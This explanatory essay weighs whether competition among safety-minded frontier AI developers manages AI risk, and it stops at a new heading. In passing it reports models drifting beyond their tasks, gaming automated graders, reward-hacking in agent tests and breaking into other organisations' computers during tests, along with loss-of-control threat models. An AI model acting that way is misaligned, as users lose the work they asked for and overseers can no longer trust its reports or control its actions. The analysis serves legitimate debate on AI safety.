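# Competition among the leading AI developers: does it offer a good chance of managing AI risks, and what are the alternatives?

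## Who is competing to build the most capable AI, and what would it mean to manage the risks?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, three companies lead: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini. Their models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The three companies compete for the same customers, and the heads of all three have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe.

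Observers disagree about whether competition is a tolerable way to develop something so dangerous. Some would rather the field be led by safety-minded developers, whose leaders publicly treat catastrophic AI risk as real and spend resources on reducing it, than by dismissive developers, whose leaders deny or ignore the risk. Calling a developer safety-minded describes its stance and doesn't guarantee that it acts responsibly. Some of these observers also hope that careful companies will push their rivals to match them. Others think the competition is the main danger, whoever takes part.

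### How far apart the developers are

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each make up a quarter of the score. About 60% of the index comes from tests whose questions or answers are kept private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically to score well.

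Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 62 points and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The order of those three matters little. Users can choose how much computation a model spends on a problem, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leaders are tied at 62 when Fable 5.2 runs one setting below its maximum. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different benchmark, built around fields such as chip design, law and biology. The order also changes quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship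 models from all three companies between 9 and 18 November.

The research group Epoch AI keeps its own capabilities index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Both models predate the November releases. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a two-point gap amounts to roughly seven weeks of progress.

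Meta and xAI are close behind, though it is hard to say how close. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had the best result on one of the nine tests in October. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has belonged to his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. In August, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) showed its model level with one of OpenAI's best at the time, on an older version of the index. By November, Musk had described the unreleased Grok 4.8 as "Not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 in two or three months, but gave no test results to support this.

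Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained model itself so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. The strongest Chinese model is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 47 on the Intelligence Index, but as of October Moonshot had not yet published its weights. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, both scored 32 that month.

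Sources conflict on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI calculates that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports nearly the same gap for hacking ability. But The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that the best Chinese models are only 3% behind, and Caixin Global (2026) gives 2.7%, from Stanford University's yearly AI Index.

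The small percentage gaps are probably due in large part to the tests. The 3% comes from a benchmark on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, and a benchmark can't show much of a gap when several models do nearly equally well on it. When Artificial Analysis moved to a harder set of tests in October, the leader's advantage over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Seven months looks like a better summary of the gap. Tom's Hardware reports that it could grow to about nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American developers make it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs.

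### What they compete for

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the top of the market as a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI under growing pressure from cheap open-weight models. It reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. The two companies watch each other's prices closely. On 9 November Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, also a fifth lower than its predecessor's.

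Revenue does not cover all of the developers' costs, so they also compete for investors. Private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations they hope will approach or pass a trillion dollars. A place at the top of the rankings helps sell those shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* treated the November launch as a boost to Anthropic's share sale.

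Researchers tend to go where the computing power is, because they want to run experiments. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this matters little while advanced chips are scarce. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Zhipu has already delayed its releases because it lacks enough chips.

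That makes governments' favour valuable. Officials in Washington decide who may buy or rent the best chips, and could ban Chinese models from the American market. They also tend to see the companies' race as the country's own. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, recounts that when several company heads backed a slowdown in 2026, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

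### How worry about AI produced the competitors

Talk of AI's dangers more or less predated the three leading companies. A 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes this history from the point of view of someone sympathetic to the people who worry about AI.

DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had written his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Another, Demis Hassabis, has said that as superintelligence gets near, it might be best to pause and analyse the systems in minute detail, with help from the world's best mathematicians. One guess, from Astral Codex Ten, is that the founders hoped to gather the talent in one place under careful leadership, so that nobody would need to hurry.

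If that was the plan, OpenAI spoiled it. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the press presented it as an effort to keep AI from destroying the world. Astral Codex Ten says it hasn't fully worked out why people who feared a race would start a second laboratory. Its best guess is that Altman thought a nonprofit would spread the gains more fairly than DeepMind would. The blog concludes that OpenAI's creation "probably started a race".

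In 2021 some of OpenAI's safety researchers left in turn and founded Anthropic, which they billed as a still more safety-conscious alternative. Within about a year they had raised $580 million. Musk also fell out with OpenAI. He founded a direct competitor, xAI, and sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected the suit because he had filed it too late, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The distrust is mutual. In August 2026 OpenAI moved to stop supplying its models to a SpaceX coding tool, saying it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to the terms of use. It relented in December, after SpaceX agreed to stronger protections.

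The motives in this history are partly guesswork, but the pattern does not depend on them. People who did not trust the existing developers with a dangerous technology kept founding new developers, and each one added to the competition.

The exception is Meta, whose head, Mark Zuckerberg, had said by 2022 that AI would be fine and that warnings of human extinction were "irresponsible". This suggests that Meta was then dismissive of the risks.

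### What could go wrong

Loss of control, the risk most particular to AI, means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. A milder, related problem already exists. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra often drifts beyond the task its user set, and that it is very good at producing whatever an automated grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. The user can shut the model down and start again, but people fear that this would not work with a sufficiently capable system.

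Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance to write malware or design a biological weapon. It can happen even if the model has no faults and follows its instructions. Misuse is especially hard to manage with open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

Concentration of power is the risk that whoever owns the most capable systems gains so much wealth and influence that elections, courts and competitors can no longer restrain them. A perfectly obedient AI would not reduce this risk and might increase it.

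Recursive self-improvement could make all three dangers worse. In this process, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster or better. Mowshowitz writes that the field is approaching this point. If he is right, a seven-week lead may grow, since the leading company would also have the most capable AI systems doing its research. People would have less time to notice a fault in one generation of models before that generation helped build the next.

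In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chances of various AI catastrophes for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Assuming companies and governments added no new precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21% from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and at 18% from the centralisation of power. They also rated competition as a serious hazard in its own right, with a 16.6% chance of a catastrophe from developers or states rushing out unsafe systems to get ahead.

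These figures are averages of opinion, and $100 billion is a fairly low threshold for a catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the probability of a catastrophe by 2030.

### Two questions that people confuse

Someone who asks whether competition among safety-minded developers is a good way to manage these risks may want to know whether the present arrangement makes catastrophe unlikely enough, or whether it is better than the alternatives people could actually bring about.

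In 2022, Astral Codex Ten asked whether readers would rather that OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using dates it said were made up. The question only compares developers, so a reader could pick OpenAI without hesitation and still expect a disaster.

In the expert survey, Saeri and colleagues also asked about a scenario in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. One risk category, "dangerous capabilities", covers AI systems able to cause mass harm through deception, hacking or weapons design, whether by misuse, malfunction or accident. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from this source within five years with no new precautions, and a 12% chance with the pragmatic ones. The precautions are much better than none, but the remaining risk is still too high in absolute terms, because many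 frameworks for governing risk would class even a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

The survey described the precautions only vaguely, so different experts may have had different policies in mind, and neither scenario eliminates competition. Even so, the same logic applies to competition, since a person can believe that the current race among worried companies is better than any achievable alternative and still far too dangerous.

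"Within reach" matters because an attempt to reach a better arrangement can fail and leave the world worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the present course carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and a better arrangement would carry 10%. If an attempt succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the world at 25%, the overall risk of trying is 17.5%, so the attempt is worth making. If failure leaves the world at 35%, the overall risk is 22.5%, and staying on the present course is safer. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous the race is and what would be ideal, but disagree about whether to try for it because they disagree about how dangerous the world would be after a failed attempt.

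## Why might safety-minded leaders be better than dismissive ones?

Supporters of the present mix of developers argue first that if the companies that worry about AI stopped building it, companies that worry less would take the lead. They also argue that a safety-minded company near the frontier can reduce the risk from its own models and from other developers' models in several ways. Many of these arguments come from people at Anthropic, which particularly needs them because its founders started a frontier company despite thinking AI was dangerous.

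### Who would take a careful developer's place?

The 2022 Astral Codex Ten post argued that if people who fear AI tried to shame the companies building it, they would do the most damage to those whose staff and leaders already took the warnings seriously, which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those three slowed down, the lead would pass to companies just behind them, such as Facebook, that cared less about safety. OpenAI would probably at least try whatever half-finished safety methods researchers had developed by then, even if that took extra time and money. The post acknowledged that its argument would be weaker if Facebook were thirty years behind OpenAI rather than four, because researchers might use the extra time to solve the problem.

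Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, defends the replacement argument in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July. He thinks too many participants in the AI race don't want to hold back. Some don't believe in the risks, and some may accept them for a chance at the most successful business of all time. He therefore disagrees with people who worry about AI when they describe the race, as they often do, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. If Anthropic quit, he expects that the rivals who don't want to hold back would be delighted and would find it easier to hire. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he thinks progress would slow only slightly.

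Karnofsky has a conflict of interest. His wife is Anthropic's president and one of its founders, which gives him a large financial stake in the company.

Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar view, with more doubt, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote the essay in late 2025, after almost seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy and just before starting a job shaping the character of Anthropic's models. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like to be. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that this thought experiment can mislead, because Anthropic's employees would be doing other work, and some of them might be more useful there.

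The replacement argument is much weaker for one worried company than for all of them together. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would lead, and the heads of both have also warned of catastrophe. A dismissive developer would probably get ahead only if all three stopped or slowed. So anyone who justifies Anthropic on the grounds that Meta or China would otherwise lead has to explain why OpenAI and Google wouldn't keep the lead. The best answer is probably that Anthropic's leaders are more worried than OpenAI's and would act on that worry in situations where OpenAI's would not. Supporting that answer requires evidence of how the companies have behaved.

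### Spending a lead on safety

A company that is far enough ahead can stop to check its work without losing first place. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies by how much time they allow for work on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, and a determined American government one to three. Without either, the best hope is Plan C, in which the leading company is willing to use a lead of two to nine months to work on the problem. In Plan D, the company's leaders mostly aren't interested, and a small internal team does what it can with a limited share of the computing power. On this account, the benefit of having a safety-minded leader is roughly the difference between Plan C and Plan D.

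Even a few months could matter, because AI systems may be doing much of the research by then. Karnofsky suggests that a few months with systems of about human ability could yield "millions of person-years" of work.

Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes what an imaginary careful company, Magma, should do. Until AI systems speed up AI research by a factor of about three, Magma should expand its capabilities aggressively and spend most of its safety budget on preparation: warning the world, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building extremely strong security. Only later would it choose between automating its research safely, joining a long coordinated pause, and leaving the race. For most of this plan, a careful company therefore behaves much like a reckless one. Outsiders can't tell the two apart until it is time to use the lead for safety, and by then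 it may be too late to intervene.

A safety-minded company also needs a lead that it can use for safety work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. This autumn OpenAI, not Anthropic, led Epoch AI's index, by seven weeks. Even a longer lead might not be enough. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* sets out a plan for a willing company that is one to 12 months ahead, but warns that the plan "doesn't ensure a high degree of safety".

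Competition among careful companies makes this worse, because every strong competitor shortens the front-runner's lead, even when the front-runner would have used it well.

### The race to the top

In a race to the top, one developer's safety practices push its rivals to match them. The phrase comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says it means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to make other companies adopt them, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good safety practices attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to compete on safety. When a company publishes detailed analyses of its own risks, the public can also oversee the whole industry better.

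Karnofsky is most enthusiastic about rivals copying each other's safety methods. In his view, a company can take a promising safety measure, find all the ways it breaks or costs too much, and fix them until a rival could adopt it without falling behind. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters that make it harder for users to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Anthropic had to work to make them function at all, and then do more work to make them cheap.

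The model for this is a campaign for cage-free eggs, which Karnofsky described in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters outside a building were often enough to get a pledge, and once some companies had given in, the rest followed quickly. Perhaps half or more of the pledges have held. Karnofsky says this worked only because the measure was cheap for the companies and still helped the animals a fair amount. He says the aim was to make the situation better, which is different from making it good.

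The race to the top has a real limit, because safety measures spread when they require little sacrifice or benefit the developer in other ways. One of the most successful measures to spread so far is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they liked. The whole industry uses it. But as Karnofsky acknowledges, some people think it spread because it makes AI more useful, and doubt that it has much to do with safety. The egg story gives no reason to think that rivals would copy a measure that delayed them by six months.

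Competition for staff is easier to observe. Amodei says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. For years he has asked each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* quotes him saying in a 2024 interview that after five such letters the other company "gets really sick of it".

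The evidence for the effect is mostly Amodei's word. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the approach but thinks it could mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice because Anthropic cares about it, and the company they turned down may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. There is some independent evidence that staff care, though. When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, hundreds of workers at its competitors signed a letter urging their own companies to refuse too, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. These employees were pressing for a rival's standards, but the letter isn't evidence that their employers adopted them.

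CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, still thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That seems to me more credible coming from a critic than from a supporter. Rivals have been less willing to follow Anthropic on politics. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company in July as the most isolated of the AI leaders, and the only frontier developer that had declined to sign an open letter led by Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia.

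In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin objects that even if good practice spreads to some developers, the most reckless frontier developer might still decide the outcome. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the model with the fewest safeguards, and a company that skips precautions might be the first to reach runaway self-improvement. Karnofsky agrees that this would be a serious problem if only Anthropic took precautions. But if the companies with most of the customers and computing power all took them, he would expect their AI systems to help detect and stop the bad ones, much as police generally prevail over criminals who follow no rules.

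The comparison with police works better for some dangers than for others. A rogue AI with a small share of the world's computing power would face many stronger systems trying to stop it. But police can succeed while failing to prevent many crimes, whereas a society has to stop every engineered pandemic. Karnofsky accepts that biological weapons are a possible exception, though he calls it theoretical.

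### Informing governments and agreeing to slow down

A frontier developer has information that outsiders lack about how its models behave in testing before release and how millions of people use them afterwards. Karnofsky counts publishing this information as a separate way to reduce risk, because it can help even if no other company changes its behaviour. Carlsmith similarly says that frontier companies are well placed to demonstrate frightening behaviour in their own models, explain the technical situation to decision-makers, and argue for the right regulations and pauses.

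Governments may also find a warning more credible when it comes from a company that would lose money if they acted on it. But people would stop listening to a company that raised the alarm every month, and Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should choose carefully when to do so. CA23 adds that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. However, Axios reports that Anthropic's peculiarities have strained its relations with policymakers in Washington and with other developers.

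Leaders who worry about AI risks should also find it easier to agree to slow down. They see a lower chance of disaster as a benefit of a mutual slowdown, whereas a dismissive leader sees only the drawbacks. One worried leader can also propose a deal to another without first having to convince them that the danger exists.

This fits badly with the replacement argument. The case for staying in the race is stronger if most rivals don't want to slow down, because a deal is then unlikely. But if most of them secretly do, the race is close to a prisoner's dilemma, and a careful company should put its effort into a deal. Karnofsky said in 2025 that he would have "egg on my face" if everyone turned out to be privately hoping to slow down, and that he would be astonished if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people developing AI in China. Several company heads have since publicly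 backed a slowdown. If they mean it, the leading companies are closer to a prisoner's dilemma than he thought.

### A worked example

Invented numbers make it easier to compare the benefit of a careful company with the harm it may do by competing. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer is in the lead when AI becomes dangerous, and 30% if a dismissive one is. Suppose also that, as things stand, there is a 40% chance that the leader will be careful. The total risk is

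0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%.

Now a new careful company enters and raises the chance of a careful leader to 70%. The total risk falls to

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%.

But the newcomer also adds competition, which may make every developer hurry more. If the extra hurry multiplies the risk by 1.375, whoever leads, the total goes back up to 22% and the newcomer has not reduced it. With any larger multiplier, the total risk is higher than it would have been without the newcomer.

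An increase in danger of more than a third is a lot for one company to cause in a crowded field, so on these numbers the newcomer looks like a good bet. It would look like a worse one in a field with only one or two serious developers, where a single entrant can turn unhurried development into a race.

The answer changes if AI is very dangerous in anyone's hands. Suppose the risk is 80% under a careful leader and 90% under a dismissive one, with everything else the same. The newcomer now reduces the total risk only from 86% to 83%, and a multiplier of about 1.04 would cancel the gain. Someone who believes these numbers has good reason to oppose the newcomer, even if they agree it is the most careful company in the industry. I suspect this explains much of the anger between people who agree about which company is best.

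The example so far leaves out the race to the top, in which the newcomer's methods could spread to its rivals and cut the risk under a dismissive leader from 30% to 20%. Even if the newcomer didn't improve the original 40% odds of a careful leader, the total risk would then be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%, the same reduction as before. A company could achieve this from second or third place, as long as its rivals still paid attention to it.

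Amodei says that the race to the top works from behind, though less powerfully, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The hard question for Anthropic is therefore how much influence it would lose by letting someone else go first. The company has not been consistent about this. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a critic's list of the company's lapses includes a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

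### Did careful developers speed up the race?

The multiplier in the example is a guess, but the history of the field gives some reason to think that it has been large. Before he founded Anthropic, Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of ChatGPT. According to a book about OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand chips, when a few dozen counted as large, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train one model. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, to gain time for safety work ahead of less careful rivals.

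In January 2020 Amodei and several colleagues who later joined him at Anthropic published research on "scaling laws", which describe how a language model improves as its developers increase its size, training data and computing power. The research showed other developers a way to build better models. GPT-3 came out later that year and led DeepMind to put more resources into language models. ChatGPT alarmed Google's leaders in late 2022, and Meta then made a full effort to compete.

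Hao disputes the usual defence that somebody else would have done all this soon anyway. She concludes that OpenAI got there first because of its unusual combination of billionaire backing, ideology and fundraising talent, and that other companies and investors, including Google, did not commit unlimited money to scaling until ChatGPT had shown that it paid. If she is right, the people most worried about AI brought it forward, perhaps by years. It is hard to be sure what would have happened without OpenAI, but Google invented the underlying technology and then left others to scale it up, which supports her view.

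Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic's researchers helped to accelerate the field, citing Amodei's work on the early GPT models, but he also thinks that some people in AI safety have been too fastidious about avoiding any such contribution. I think a better reply is that one company may affect the pace of the field less now than it did then. Only a handful of companies were trying to scale language models in 2020, so one more made a large difference. Now the money and knowledge are widespread, and one company leaving would slow progress much less. This argument defends staying in the race today but not having started it, and people should be wary the next time a careful founder proposes to enter a new race for everyone's benefit.

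People in the field were already divided about this in 2024, when *Big Picture AI Safety* collected interviews about the AI safety movement's mistakes. Among the most common answers were supporting the leading companies, which interviewees said had led to racing, and calling for an unhelpful pause. The interviewees were not a representative sample.

Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how the acceleration can continue even when everyone means well. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and had left about three months earlier. He writes that if you believe your company will do more good than its competitors, keeping it ahead looks like altruism, and compromises on safety that keep it ahead become easier to justify. He says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later meant to stay near the frontier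 without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing forward as desirable. He was disturbed by how much it took for the company to make any decision that risked falling behind.

Another former employee, Jacob Coxon, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. Money may add to that pressure. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the company's share sale in November raised $81 billion and that nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires.

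Anthropic's leaders may be right that they are more careful than their rivals, but the argument that careful developers should lead, once accepted, justifies almost any amount of speed. Amodei replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. His account alone can't settle whether it has done so often enough, or whether it has kept its promises when doing so became difficult.

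### Is the best practice good enough?

Mowshowitz accepts that the race to the top exists, but thinks that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence so that it can take part, and that this encourages its competitors to do both. That might be a fair trade if Anthropic's standards were high enough. Mowshowitz thinks they are still "woefully inadequate", so Anthropic pushes its competitors strongly towards superintelligence, and towards precautions that won't be sufficient when they reach it.

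The advantage of having safety-minded leaders depends largely on how hard the safety problems are. Amodei believes people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic looks good if the problems are hard but solvable by competent people who care and run their operations well. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for every developer.

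Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he is on the more pessimistic side of this divide. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits, and says neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have AI systems that people don't fully understand solve the problem in a hurry. He thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to try building superintelligence. In his view, the only good justification for building it is that somebody else may build it otherwise, and he wants governments and companies to remove that justification by restraining everyone.

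The reply to Mowshowitz is that inadequate precautions can still be better than none. This is true, and Karnofsky would say the same about cage-free eggs. He gives things a roughly 50% chance of going well if the world remains reckless, which leaves plenty of room for easy improvements to help. But half-measures can do harm if they reassure people. A government that sees a respectable company with a large safety team may conclude that the experts have the risks under control and put off regulation. Carlsmith similarly worries that the public may see safety researchers taking jobs at AI companies as an endorsement, and he published his doubts partly to prevent that.

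### Can good intentions make up for missing science?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, reject the comparison between careful and dismissive leaders. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, argues that present methods don't produce AI systems that do what their operators intend, and that nobody knows how to fix this. It compares AI with the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded even though physicists understood it and its operators had safety manuals, which they neglected. AI developers don't even have such manuals. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it makes no difference who wins the race, because an AI doesn't simply take on the preferences of whoever is in charge of it.

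In terms of the worked example, they put both risks so close to 100% that a careful leader gains almost nothing.

Karnofsky thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat two kinds of failure as one. An AI system can have goals its developers didn't want without trying to take over the world, just as people have bad impulses and still do useful work. He agrees that today's systems aren't aligned, but sees only small signs that they seek power. If that stays true until they are about as capable as human researchers, people could use them to work out how to make stronger systems safe. He admits that later training methods may make matters worse. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a method that works on weaker systems may fail on a superintelligence, and that nobody would get a second try.

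I don't think the available evidence can settle this, but a leader's attitude could matter even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. A careful leader might see the danger coming, stop, and persuade others to do the same, while a dismissive one would carry on. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

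## Do safety-minded developers behave differently?

If leaders who worry about AI risks make a developer safer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should do better than companies whose leaders worry less. Outside experts give these three companies higher marks for safety, and the three publish far more about their models' dangers. But in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

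### What the ratings measure

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It used 37 indicators and drew on company documents, news reports and its survey of the companies. Seven researchers and policy experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, then graded the companies in six areas. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as zero.

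| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
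| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three developers whose heads have warned of catastrophe take the top three places. However, every company got its lowest or joint-lowest grade in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as people. The experts said even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest only because they had done more research and supported more outside researchers.

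The gap between companies also depends on which area the experts were grading. Anthropic is three full grades ahead of xAI on governance, which covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers, but little more than one grade ahead on existential safety. Z.ai and Alibaba are well behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind in five areas but nearly match them on current harms, where the grades are based on tests of the models and a record of incidents. This suggests that some of the difference in the overall grades comes from how much the companies write down and publish.

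The Future of Life Institute acknowledges much of this problem. It can't verify what companies say about themselves, and it often can't tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose that. Companies also get credit on two of the indicators for cooperating with the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't answer the survey.

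Mistral, a French company, objected that the method doesn't suit developers of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some safeguards, since a developer can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers. But the developer can still test the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and testing matters more when nobody can take the model back.

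*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. The study looked only at these written policies, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept.

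A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 51%. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes for a race to the top, because each of these practices was already public and acceptable to at least one company. The frameworks were still fairly new, though, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's written commitments may not match what it does.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, avoids that problem by testing the models themselves. Its tracker, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, covers how models behave as agents. One set of 25 scenarios measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did it 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google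 DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A gap of fifty percentage points is hard to explain by differences in disclosure. But the pattern doesn't follow the leaders' attitudes either, because Google DeepMind did worse than xAI. That comparison may be unfair to Google, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is not one of its strongest models. The tests may also miss some cheating, because the best score went to GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz accuses of playing to automated graders. On another test, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best.

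### What developers publish about dangerous abilities

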